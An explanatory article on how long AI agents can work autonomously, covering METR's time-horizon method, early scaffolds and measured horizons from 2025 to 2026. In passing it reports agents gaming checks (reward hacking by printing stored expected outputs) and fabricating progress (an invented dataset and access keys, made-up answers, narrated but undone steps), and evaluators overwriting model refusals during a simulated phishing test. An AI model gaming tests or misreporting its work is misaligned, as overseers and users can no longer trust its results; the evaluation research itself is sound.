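# How Long Language Models Can Work on Their Own: Growth Across Model Generations

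## What counts as a long run, and how its length is measured

Large language models are neural networks that take in text and produce more text. On its own, a model can answer a question or write a page of code. Since 2022, developers have also connected models to software tools. The model issues a command, a program runs it and returns the result as text, and the model chooses the next command. These systems now fix bugs, write programs, run experiments and prove theorems, and by late 2026 some work for days towards one goal. People now commonly compare model generations (a developer's successive releases) by how large a job they can finish without help.

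Much of the measurement comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. It concentrates on software, cybersecurity and AI research, partly because it thinks ability in those fields bears on catastrophic risk. Running time alone doesn't show how complex a job is. A program may run for thirty hours because the job is complex, because the program is slow, or because someone has queued a thousand small jobs.

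### The parts of a run

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes a small software job that takes a skilled person 56 minutes. The job is to write a Python script that converts data files from one layout to another. The rules of conversion aren't written down, so the person has to infer them from example files.

An agent is a language model in a loop where it can use tools, see the results and act again. Given the conversion job, it opens the examples, guesses a rule, writes a script, runs it, finds the dates in the wrong order and changes the script. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, uses the word more narrowly. It defines the agent as only the model and its prompting, which together pick the next action, and calls everything around them the harness.

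A scaffold, also called a harness, is the software that gives a model its tools, memory, plans, checks or helper agents. The conversion job needs very little of it. The basic scaffold that Kwa and colleagues used for most models offered Python, a command line and some simple trimming to keep the text within the model's limit. A more elaborate scaffold might keep a written plan or start another agent to review the script. Any success rate therefore measures a model and a scaffold together, and researchers disagree about how much the scaffold contributes. Chen and colleagues think it is often what limits the length of job an agent can finish. But METR (2026) compared Claude Code and Codex, the coding scaffolds of Anthropic and OpenAI, with its own default scaffolds, and neither did better with the two models it tested.

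Hand-prompting means writing instructions that tell the model how to do a particular job. An example is "List every field, compare the date formats, then test on the third file", where the person does part of the planning for the model. "Convert these files to match the examples" is not hand-prompting, because it only sets the goal. Kwa and colleagues wrote no task-specific prompts for their agents, apart from a simple set-up for the shortest tasks.

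A run is one uninterrupted attempt at a goal, by one agent or a team of agents, from the first instruction to the final result. An intervention is a correction, hint, decision or restart that a person supplies during the run. If the owner of the files looks in after ten minutes and types that the dates are in American order, the script may come out right, but the run no longer shows whether the agent would have found the date problem alone. A run differs from a session, which Chen and colleagues define as a continuous period of contact between user and agent. A session can contain several runs or only part of one.

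Last, a verifier is anything that can check a result automatically, such as a test suite or a proof checker. For the conversion job, it could be a program that compares the script's output with files known to be correct. The agent can use a verifier during a run to find its own mistakes, and an evaluator can use one afterwards to score the run. A weak verifier leaves room for reward hacking, which is getting a task scored as a success without doing what the task's author intended. For example, the script could store the expected files and print them. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model from November 2025, it estimated a time horizon (a measure explained below) of 2 hours 42 minutes if it counted reward-hacked runs as failures, and 3 hours 50 minutes if it counted them as successes.

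### Dependence and quantity

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the organisation publishes its measurements, counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task. Searching ten million words for a few stray facts is similar, since many people (or many parallel calls to a model) could each take a portion. METR's typical example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new fault that only makes sense to someone who remembers what has already been tried.

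The conversion job can grow in either way. A thousand folders, each with its own unrelated rules, would multiply the work without making any one folder harder. One large set of files that refer to each other could instead contain dependent sub-problems, which can't be solved separately because solving one requires the result of another. For example, correcting the dates might show that the old system matched customers to orders by date, so some orders now belong to the wrong customer. Repairing those might then show that two price lists had been merged by mistake.

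Simple arithmetic distinguishes the two kinds of growth. Let W be the total work in a job, in hours, and D the length, also in hours, of the longest chain of steps that must happen in order. If n equally fast agents share the job, they need at least W/n hours to do all the work between them. They also need at least D hours, because each step in the chain must wait for the one before it. For the thousand mathematics problems, W is 1,000 and D is 1, so a thousand agents could finish in an hour. For a job with 100 hours of work and a 20-hour chain, five agents might finish in 20 hours, and five hundred agents would still need 20.

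Adding agents therefore raises the total work a run can contain much more than it lengthens the chain of dependent steps the run can complete. A team can still move along the chain faster than a single agent, for example by trying four possible fixes at once and keeping the one that works, instead of testing them one by one. But by itself, a large total of agent-hours is weak evidence of sustained work. An early mistake also does the most damage in a long chain, because the error affects every later step.

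METR's measure is meant to capture the length of the chain of steps in a task. In a January 2026 note on the method's limits, METR (2026) describes a horizon as an amount of "serial human labor" that a model can replace. It is less clear whether human time captures this. David Rein, one of the METR researchers behind the measure, explained the reasoning in *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP. He said models could already solve olympiad problems that defeat nearly everyone, yet still failed at slightly involved everyday errands. Rein's team wanted to factor out expertise and measure something closer to the number of actions a task requires, so it timed people who already had the relevant skills.

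The host, Daniel Filan, pointed out to Rein that people who can multiply two-digit numbers by hand need a couple of minutes to do it, and people who can solve a simple differential equation need about as long, yet the equation seems harder in some way that the time doesn't capture. Rein agreed that this was speculative territory. He also mentioned that one task in METR's own suite, an attack on a modified version of an old hashing algorithm (a method of reducing data to a short fingerprint), depends more on knowledge than on a long series of actions. The hours in METR's results therefore reflect mostly how much has to happen in sequence, but also how much one has to know.

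### Four measures of length

Human working time is how long a skilled person needs for the job, which is 56 minutes for the file conversion. Run time is how long the agent works. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. They often write the code in one go and have less to look up. METR does not report exact run times because they also depend on the hardware and the company serving the model.

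Long run times are easy to overinterpret for the same reason. A commenter in tdko's thread on the forum LessWrong, annoyed by publicity about a thirty-hour run, pointed out that anyone can make an old model "work continuously" for thirty hours by slowing down its output. This is a fair objection to using run time as a measure of ability, but a particular thirty-hour run may still have accomplished something, so one has to look at what it produced.

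Length can also be measured in steps. Chen and colleagues define a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions or actions between start and completion, and treat it as a property of the task. In practice, the count varies with the agent. One model might convert the files in six large steps and another in sixty small ones, though both have done the same job.

The context window is a property of the model. It is the amount of text the model can take into account at once, counted in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A run can continue well past this limit if the scaffold uses compaction, which replaces the earlier part of the run with a summary. Chen and colleagues note that compaction can let a model with a short window work through a task of many steps, at some risk of losing a detail that matters later. Even a model with a very large window may start every session without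 any information from the last one. The window also differs from a token budget, which covers all the text of an attempt from start to finish. METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt and found only modest benefit beyond the first 5 million.

### The time-horizon method

A model's time horizon is the task length at which it is predicted to succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a human expert takes to do the work. Human time, which *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) calls a "common currency," puts a three-second question about file names and an eight-hour programming project on one scale.

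METR measures a task's length by how long people take to complete it. For the original study, Kwa and colleagues collected more than 800 timed human attempts, totaling 2,529 hours, at 170 tasks in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. The participants on the longer tasks were professionals with about five years' experience on average. They worked in the same computer environment as the agents, with their screens recorded, and earned bonuses for finishing and for finishing fast. METR excludes failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the remaining times, so that one very slow person doesn't dominate the figure.

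By January 2026 the suite had grown to 228 tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 29% of the task lengths are expert estimates rather than measured human times. Measured times are even less common for the longest tasks. In its announcement of the enlarged suite, METR (2026) reports them for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

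Each model, run as an agent, then attempts every task several times, because it can pass a task once and fail it the next time. The original study used about eight attempts per task, and METR's current procedure uses six. A program scores each attempt as a pass or a fail. If a task is scored on a scale, METR sets the pass mark at roughly human level, so half-finished work mostly counts as a fail. Staff also check suspicious runs for reward hacking.

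What remains is to draw a curve through the passes and failures. METR uses a logistic curve, an S-shape that runs from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log2 h − log2 t)))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% horizon and b is the slope, which sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The fitting procedure finds the h and b that best match the model's record. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the formula gives one half. Because the logarithm is to base 2, each doubling of the task's length multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by the same factor, exp(−b).

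GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, makes a convenient example. METR originally published a 50% horizon of 137 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. Going from 25 minutes up to 137 takes log2(137/25), or 2.45 doublings. The slope is therefore 1.386/2.45, about 0.56. (METR's later report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gives GPT-5's 80% horizon as 26 minutes, which makes hardly any difference.)

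Given h and b, one can calculate the predicted success rate for a task of any length. An eight-hour task is 480 minutes, which is 1.81 doublings above 137 minutes. Multiplying 1.81 by the slope gives 1.02, and 1/(1 + exp(1.02)) is roughly 0.26, or 26%. The same calculation gives about 67% for the 56-minute conversion job. Both percentages are calculated from the curve rather than measured, and GPT-5's true success rate on eight-hour tasks could be far from 26%.

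When METR moved to the enlarged task suite, its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214 (95% confidence interval 117 to 480), although the model had not changed. Using 214 in the formula with the same slope raises the predicted success rate on eight-hour tasks from 26% to 34%.

The estimated horizon also depends on the shape of the curve, so a better record can sometimes produce a shorter horizon. In a March 2026 research note, METR (2026) altered the results of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The model's occasional failures on easy tasks had flattened the whole curve, and a flatter curve reaches 50% success at a longer task length.

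Nguyen and Fithian question the assumption that every doubling is equally hard. They refitted the data with a more flexible curve and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, but that difficulty climbs steadily beyond that. On their account, going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are a factor of ten. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. I would not rely on any single horizon to better than a factor of two, since METR's error bars have historically been about that wide in each direction.

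### What a horizon does not mean

A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the task, not how long a model can work before it breaks down. The run may take a fraction of the two hours.

It also does not mean that the model can do every two-hour task, or even that it has a 50% chance on each one. METR looked at GPT-5 on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had results that varied from run to run on the rest. This breakdown is more useful than the average to someone with a particular job to hand over, because trying again helps with the tasks that vary but wastes money on those that always fail.

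Horizons can be quite different outside software. METR's January note reports that horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, while those for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. Even within software, a task's length depends on who is timed doing it. In a small test on METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the people who maintained the code, and that the agents' success rates fitted the contractors' times. If that ratio holds elsewhere, a task that takes a newcomer two hours might take someone who knows the project 7 to 24 minutes.

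A horizon does not measure the share of a job that a model can automate. Some work is only worth handing over at a success rate of 98% or more, and *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the revised version of the original paper, found that raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% made horizons four to six times shorter. METR adds that doubling the horizon need not double the automation. A model that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each failure takes a person longer to sort out.

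Real jobs are also messier than test tasks. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of mess, such as unclear goals or having to coordinate with others in real time. The average score was 3.2 and no task exceeded 8, while they estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Each extra point was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower than the task's length alone would predict. None of METR's tasks involves going back and forth with a person. METR points out that if a model one day had a three-year horizon, the existing tasks could not show whether it could complete a three-year project alone or only with the feedback a manager normally gives.

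## 2022 to 2024: runs held together by hand-built scaffolds

Language models from 2022 to 2024 often lost track of a job after a few steps, so researchers wrote software around them, called scaffolds, to keep the job going. Those models are now obsolete, but their scaffolds are a baseline for judging how much scaffolding later models still needed.

### ReAct: reason, act, observe

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) described the loop that AutoGPT, SWE-agent and many other agents adopted. In each round, the model first writes a thought, which is a note in plain language about what to do next. It then issues a command (the action) and receives the result (the observation).

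Suppose a model is asked which of two magazines is older. It writes that it should look up the first magazine and issues a search command. The program returns the opening sentences of the Wikipedia article. The model notes the year 1844, then looks up the second magazine and notes 1989. It compares the two years and ends the run with a "finish" command that contains its answer.

In the paper's notation, the model at step t reads a context c_t, which holds all observations and actions so far, and picks its next action from a set A. ReAct enlarges that set to A ∪ L, where L is all possible text. Text chosen from L, called a thought, doesn't affect the outside world and is only added to the context, so that c_(t+1) = (c_t, thought) and the model can use the thought later.

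Yao and colleagues ran most of their tests on PaLM, a Google model, without training it for the task. They showed the model the format through worked examples written by hand, six for HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from several Wikipedia passages, and three for the fact-checking test Fever. The runs were very short by later standards. The researchers capped them at seven steps on HotpotQA and five on Fever because more steps did not improve the results.

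ReAct's results were mixed. It answered 27.4% of the HotpotQA questions correctly, slightly fewer than the 29.4% the same model got right by reasoning without looking anything up. On Fever it did better, scoring 60.9% against 56.3%. It was most successful on ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. It beat systems trained on thousands of examples by 34 percentage points on ALFWorld and 10 on WebShop. The researchers read a sample of failed HotpotQA runs and attributed 47% of the failures to faulty reasoning. The model frequently got stuck repeating its earlier thoughts and actions.

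*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputed that the loop explained ReAct's success. Its experiments on ALFWorld traced the success to how closely the worked examples resembled the task, and trivial changes to the examples, such as swapping in synonyms, lowered performance. Yao and colleagues had reported that performance held up across different selections of examples. Both findings can be true, since replacing one example with another of the same type preserves the resemblance. If the critics are right, whoever wrote the examples had already done part of the planning.

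### AutoGPT and BabyAGI: task lists and stored memory

In spring 2023, two open-source programs were meant to work without the worked examples and let the model set its own tasks. Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT on 30 March. The user types a goal, and the program has GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, break it into smaller tasks and work through them. Sequoia Capital's *Exploring Autonomous Agents* lists the parts as an initial prompt, a set of actions, a message history and a workspace where the agent can write files and code. LangChain's documentation page *AutoGPT* describes the program as long-term memory plus a prompt for working without user input.

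BabyAGI was even simpler. Its author, a venture capitalist who posts as yoheinakajima, cut it down to 140 lines, 105 of them code. The user writes the first task. The script sends that task to the model, stores the answer in a database, prompts the model for new tasks that follow from the answer, prompts it again to order the list by priority, and takes the next task from the top. It also retrieves earlier answers from the database as context. The script has no natural end, and its instructions warn that running it continuously can use a lot of paid model calls.

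The first version of BabyAGI "executed" a task by asking the model to respond to it, so the output was more text. It could add tasks to its task list and remove them without anything happening outside the program. Fortune (2023) nonetheless reported that BabyAGI could plan and automatically execute a campaign to gain Twitter followers.

The reviewer in Tom's Hardware's *Auto-GPT and BabyAGI Are AI’s New Hotness, But They Suck Right Now* played with both programs over a couple of weeks and couldn't find a single practical job that either did well. GPT-4 also made plenty of mistakes in ordinary conversation, where a person could notice them, but the agents carried on in the wrong direction. Yang, Yue and He (2023), in *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making*, tested AutoGPT-style agents on WebShop and ALFWorld and got significantly better results by adding suggestions from a second model that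 had learned from examples of the task. However, this brought back the task-specific preparation that AutoGPT was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Voyager: a curriculum, a skill library and self-checking

The most successful scaffold of 2023 was *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), an agent built on GPT-4 that explored the video game Minecraft without human help. Minecraft has no set goal, and players dig up materials and make tools from them. Making better tools takes a series of dependent steps, because players need wooden tools to collect stone, stone tools to collect iron, and iron tools to collect diamonds.

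The scaffold first sends GPT-4 a description of the player's belongings, surroundings and health, lists the tasks completed and failed so far, and asks for a new task that isn't too hard. Wang and colleagues call this step the automatic curriculum. GPT-4 then writes a short program to do the task, using ready-made commands for things like mining a block. The scaffold runs the program and returns any programming errors and messages from the game, for example that the player needs two more planks. GPT-4 uses this feedback to revise the program. A second instance of GPT-4 judges whether the task is complete and, if not, suggests what to change. After four failed attempts, the scaffold asks for a different task. If the program works, the scaffold saves it in a skill library under a short description, and later retrieves the five saved programs that look most relevant to a new task.

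Voyager made or found 63 different items in 160 rounds, 3.3 times as many as the other agents in the comparison. The item count mostly measures how much an agent collected, so tools are a better test of whether it can complete a long chain of steps. Voyager made iron tools in all three trials, after an average of 21 rounds. A version of AutoGPT that the researchers had rebuilt for Minecraft also made them in all three, but took an average of 135 rounds. Voyager was the only agent to make a diamond tool, which it did in one of three trials.

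Wang and colleagues then removed or replaced the parts one at a time. Replacing the curriculum with random tasks reduced the number of items by 93%. A hand-designed curriculum also did worse than GPT-4's, in part because it ignored the player's current situation. Removing the second GPT-4 instance that checked the work reduced the number of items by 73%. Without the skill library, progress levelled off late in the run and the agent never reached diamond. The agent also obtained 5.7 times as many items when GPT-4 wrote the code as when its predecessor, GPT-3.5, did.

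In a fresh world with four new goals, Voyager succeeded in all 12 attempts. Without its library it still succeeded in 11, though it generally took longer. AutoGPT failed all 12 on its own and succeeded in 4 when the researchers gave it Voyager's library. These numbers are rough, with only three attempts per goal, but the library seems to have saved Voyager work it could mostly have redone, while AutoGPT seems to have needed it to reach any of the goals.

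GPT-4 could therefore choose a sensible next step in 2023, provided that a scaffold kept the records, supplied the relevant facts and prompted it. Even then, it sometimes proposed making a copper sword, which the game doesn't have. The checker also made mistakes, and once failed to recognize spider string as evidence that the player had beaten a spider.

### What ARC Evals found in 2023

ARC Evals, the group that became METR, tested agents on the open internet and on ordinary computers. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) examined how close agents were to earning money, copying themselves onto new machines and adapting when a plan failed. The group built three agents on versions of GPT-4 and one on Claude. Each attempted 12 tasks, from finding a password in a file system to retraining a small language model to handle longer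 texts.

Of the 48 runs, 9 succeeded and 3 succeeded partly. All four agents found the password. The other five successes came from making a phone call through an online service, listing the most-read BBC articles and looking up a figure on Wikipedia. No agent completed any of the remaining eight tasks. The agents often made plausible plans and got many single steps right, but they failed to overcome the difficulties they encountered.

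Agents often got stuck in loops. One agent ended more than half of its unfinished tasks repeating the same unsuccessful action. Agents also misdiagnosed errors, for example by deciding that a password was invalid when the fault was in their own code.

Others lost track of the goal or of facts they needed to reach it. In a simulated phishing attack on a student who had agreed to take part, a GPT-4 agent took more than a hundred actions. Early on, it gave a helper agent the background research without mentioning the student's university. The helper researched someone else with the same name, and the agent wrote its email around that person's interests. The agent never corrected the mistake. It then built an unconvincing login page and ended the run stuck in a loop, clicking the wrong part of a web page.

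Some agents made up their progress. One agent, asked to count the dogs in a picture, decided to train its own image-recognition model and invented a dataset and the access keys for it. Another was asked to find a company's new employees and made up an answer. A third narrated the steps of a task without doing them. In 2023, an agent that couldn't find the result of Austria's 2022 presidential election decided to wait until the results were out.

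These runs had some human help. An overseer checked actions with outside effects, simulated some replies and repaired faults in the browsing tool. When a model refused a task, the overseer replaced the refusal with a sentence such as "I will make a plan to accomplish this task". The overseer did this ten times in the phishing run, for about 6% of the agent's actions. The replacements contained no hints about how to do the task, so they hardly explain the successes, but a real user would have had to deal with the refusals.

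Kinniment and colleagues were cautious about what such a small test could rule out. They thought better scaffolds might soon improve results, because loops and invented results can depend on how the scaffold presents a question. Training also looked promising, since the released version of GPT-4 completed a few more tasks than an earlier version in nearly the same scaffold, even though OpenAI had not trained it for these tasks.

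### SWE-agent: software tools made for a model

By 2024, much of the work on scaffolds had moved to SWE-bench, a collection of 2,294 real problems from 12 Python projects. The agent receives a project's code and a user's report of a problem, and must change the code so that the project's tests pass. The first baseline, in October 2023, scored 1.96%, according to *Long-Horizon Autonomy*, an online survey of agents.

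Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-agent*, reasoned that programmers work faster with a good code editor than with a bare command line, and that a model might too. They left OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo unchanged and redesigned the commands it used. A file viewer shows at most 100 numbered lines and reports how many lie above and below. An edit command replaces a range of lines and displays the result. Before an edit is accepted, a syntax checker scans it for errors such as a stray bracket. If it finds one, the scaffold discards the edit and prompts the model to try again. Search commands list up to 50 matches, and if there are more, the scaffold prompts the model to narrow the search. To save space, the scaffold shortens all but the last five command results to one line each.

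SWE-agent solved 12.47% of the full SWE-bench benchmark, compared with 3.8% for the best earlier system, which couldn't run commands. The researchers used SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 simpler bug fixes, to find out which parts of SWE-agent helped.

| Version, all with GPT-4 Turbo | Share of 300 problems solved |
|---|---|
| Full SWE-agent | 18.0% |
| Plain shell, with a worked demonstration | 11.0% |
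| Plain shell, without a demonstration | 7.3% |
| SWE-agent without its editor | 10.3% |
| Editor without the syntax checker | 15.0% |
| No special search commands | 15.7% |
| Search showing one match at a time | 12.0% |
| Viewer showing the whole file | 12.7% |
| Full history instead of shortened results | 15.0% |

The paper's headline figure for SWE-agent's advantage over the shell is 10.7 percentage points, but that compares SWE-agent given a demonstration with a shell agent given none. When both have a demonstration, the gap is 7 points. Most of that gap seems to come from the editor, since SWE-agent without it did no better than the shell. The smaller differences are less reliable, because 3 points on this test is only nine problems.

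A badly designed tool could be worse than none. When the search command showed one match at a time, as many editors for people do, the model tended to step through every match until it used up its budget or context window. Failed edits were also hard to recover from. An edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but only 57.2% after one failed attempt. Repeated failed edits accounted for 23.4% of the failures on the 300 problems, even with the syntax checker in place.

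*SWE-agent* treats models as a new kind of user that needs interfaces designed for it. *From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* (2026) calls such interfaces "transitional mechanisms" and argues for redesigning the underlying software so that machines can use it directly. In late 2025, much simpler coding scaffolds dropped most of the special commands because newer models could manage with the shell.

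### Agentless: the steps fixed in advance

In *Agentless*, Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024) did not let the model choose its next step. They argued that agents of the time used complicated tools badly, strayed from the task during runs of 30 or 40 turns, and failed to filter out misleading information.

The program always follows the same order. It first gives the model a list of the project's files and has it pick the ones that look suspicious, and a separate text search adds more files. Next it shows the model only the outlines of those files and has it pick the relevant functions, then shows the full code of those functions and has it pick the exact places to edit. The model then writes 40 candidate fixes, as well as tests meant to reproduce the bug. The program runs these tests and the project's existing ones, discards the weaker fixes and submits the one that appears most often among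 the rest.

Agentless solved 32.0% of the 300 problems at an average cost of $0.70, using OpenAI's GPT-4o. SWE-agent with the same model solved 18.3% at $2.53. Replacing GPT-4o with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet inside SWE-agent raised its score only to 23.0%. On this benchmark, changing the scaffold made more difference than changing the model. Some closed commercial systems scored higher than Agentless, up to 43.0%, but their developers did not publish how they worked.

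Part of the advantage probably came from writing 40 fixes and choosing among them, rather than from the fixed order itself. The choosing was imperfect. The program found a test that seemed to reproduce the bug for 213 of the problems, but only 94 of those tests showed that the bug was fixed when the researchers supplied the correct fix. The benchmark also suited the method, because every problem involved the same two steps of finding the faulty lines and changing them. A fixed order does not help when the second half of a job depends on what turns up in the first.

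### Five functions of a long run

*An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2026) describes a long run as one that outlasts its resources, such as the context window or a person's attention. When a resource runs out, a person or the architecture around the model has to take over its function. The table similarly shows who or what performed each function in the early systems, with the model as a third possibility. "Scaffold" includes any procedure that someone programmed in advance, and "person" means that someone provided worked examples or a starting task, or acted during the run.

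| System | Planning | Memory | Tool handling | Error recovery | Deciding when the work is finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | Model, guided by a person's examples | Scaffold | Scaffold | Model | Model, within the scaffold's step limit |
| AutoGPT | Model | Scaffold | Scaffold | Model | Model or person |
| BabyAGI, first version | Model, from a person's first task | Scaffold | None | None | Person |
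| Voyager | Model, when the scaffold asks | Scaffold | Scaffold | Model and scaffold | Second model instance for each task; scaffold for the run |
| ARC Evals agents | Model | Scaffold | Scaffold, with repairs by a person | Model | Model, or stopping rules |
| SWE-agent | Model, guided by a person's demonstration | Scaffold | Scaffold | Scaffold and model | Model, within the scaffold's budget |
| Agentless | Scaffold | Scaffold | Scaffold | Scaffold | Scaffold |

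The scaffold always provided the memory, while the model usually did the planning. Recovery from errors was the weak point. When it depended on the model alone, as in ReAct and the ARC Evals agents, runs often ended in loops.

SWE-agent's successful runs took a median of 12 steps, while its failed runs averaged 21. The scaffold cut off any run that had spent $4, but Yang and colleagues suspected that a larger budget would solve few more problems, since 93% of the solved problems came from runs that had stopped before reaching the limit.

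## From one hour to days: measured task length, March 2025 to November 2026

METR's time horizon rates every model by how long its tasks take people, which makes it possible to compare results as different as twelve steps in SWE-agent and an iron tool in Minecraft. METR has published time horizons since March 2025, and its chart of them has become the best-known evidence that models can complete longer jobs.

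### The March 2025 paper

Kwa and colleagues tested 13 models on 170 tasks from three collections. The shortest 66 were single steps that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Another 97 came from HCAST, whose tasks range from one-minute Wikipedia lookups to jobs of around 30 hours. The remaining seven, from RE-Bench, were open-ended machine-learning research problems, each meant to take an expert eight hours. Models from before 2023 failed every task longer than a minute, so the measurements could extend back to 2019 only because they included the single-step tasks.

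The horizons ranged from about two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) to 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. The GPT-2 figure is partly assumed, because the model's context window was too small for the scaffold. The researchers gave it zero on all the longer tasks because the much stronger GPT-3 had scored zero on them.

Plotted on a logarithmic scale against release dates, the horizons lie close to a straight line:

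log2 h = a + d/T

Here h is the horizon, d is the release date in days, a is a constant and T is the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues estimated T at 212 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. The 80% horizon doubled at nearly the same pace, every 213 days, but was much shorter, at about 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The researchers trusted the slope of this line more than any single point on it. If the two-hour tasks in the suite are unusually easy for models, all the horizons will be too long, which moves the line up without making it steeper.

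The slope Kwa and colleagues found depended on which models they included. Using only models from 2023 onwards and leaving out the single-step tasks, they got a doubling time of 191 days. Using only models from 2024, they got 104 days. They could not tell whether growth had sped up, since they had just six models from 2024 and early 2025. They also tried SWE-bench Verified, a checked selection from the benchmark used for SWE-agent, and got a doubling time of about 70 days. They distrusted that figure because the annotators had underestimated how long the easiest tasks take, which makes older models look weaker than they were and growth look faster.

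To find out why horizons had grown, METR had contractors read the runs in five groups of tasks where newer models had improved a lot. The contractors noticed better tool use, better reasoning and code, and a greater ability to change course after a mistake. Kwa and colleagues then sorted 31 failed runs by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, by type of failure. GPT-4 repeated a failed action in 12 of its runs, much like the looping agents ARC Evals described in 2023, while o1 did so in 2. o1 more often gave up early or submitted an answer without checking it, in 16 runs compared with 8 for GPT-4. The comparison is a little unfair to o1 because its failures came on harder tasks.

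The researchers suspected that part of the recent growth came from reinforcement learning on tasks that take many actions. In reinforcement learning, developers train a model by rewarding it for successful outcomes. The researchers did not know whether this training would keep producing such gains. The first gains might have been the easiest, in which case growth would slow again.

As the first section described, models succeeded less often on messier tasks, but they improved on them just as quickly. On tasks under an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points from the start of 2023 in both the messier and the cleaner half of the suite. This is some evidence that the trend holds for messier work, though even the messier half contained nothing as messy as writing a research paper.

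Kwa and colleagues also estimated when a model might reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. Their worked example starts from o1, whose measured horizon was 39 minutes. A working month is 257 times as long, which is 8 doublings, or 4.8 years at 218 days per doubling. An error in the growth rate would change this forecast far more than an error in the starting horizon. If the true doubling time were twice as long, the wait would also double, while halving o1's horizon would add only one doubling, or 0.6 years. The full analysis gave an 80% interval from late 2028 to early 2031 for reaching the month-long horizon. On the faster 2024–2025 trend, half the probability fell in 2027 and early 2028.

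### Time Horizon 1.1

By the end of 2025, the best models were passing most of the tasks in the suite. In January 2026, METR introduced a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks. It added 73 tasks. It also removed 15 and revised 53, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring program had errors or an agent could easily cheat. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though the lengths of all but five of those 31 are estimates.

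METR re-estimated 14 models. The table gives seven of them, with 95% intervals for the new suite.

| Model | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | 1.6–6.9 min |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 min | 3.6 min | 1.6–7.5 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 60 min | 32–106 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 min | 101 min | 58–170 min |
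| o3 | 94 min | 121 min | 74–201 min |
| GPT-5 | 138 min | 214 min | 117–480 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 320 min | 170–729 min |

Estimates for the older models fell and those for the newer ones rose, which made the trend steeper. The doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for models since 2024. It stayed at 196 days for the whole period since 2019, but METR reused its old values for the models from before 2023 instead of retesting them.

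The models had not improved between the two sets of measurements, but the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell by a fifth. METR attributed this mostly to the new tasks, which probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty, and acknowledged that it had no strict rule for choosing tasks. It had also changed its testing software, but a side-by-side comparison showed that this made little difference.

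Estimates for one model can vary for similar reasons. For o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from April 2025, METR's January comparison lists 94 minutes on the old suite and 121 on the new one, while *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* gives about 110. These differences are small compared with the roughly ninetyfold growth from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 on the new suite, but they matter when comparing two models released a few months apart.

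### Claude Opus 4.6 and the 16-hour limit

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and METR first estimated its horizon at 14.5 hours. In March, METR corrected this to about 12 hours after finding a mistake in its curve-fitting program. According to METR's modelling note, the program penalized steep curves, which made every curve slightly too flat and led it to overestimate the horizons of strong models. Removing the penalty lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

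The remaining uncertainty was much larger than the correction. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the model's 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than 12 times the bottom, a difference of about 3.6 doublings, or roughly 16 months of progress at 131 days per doubling.

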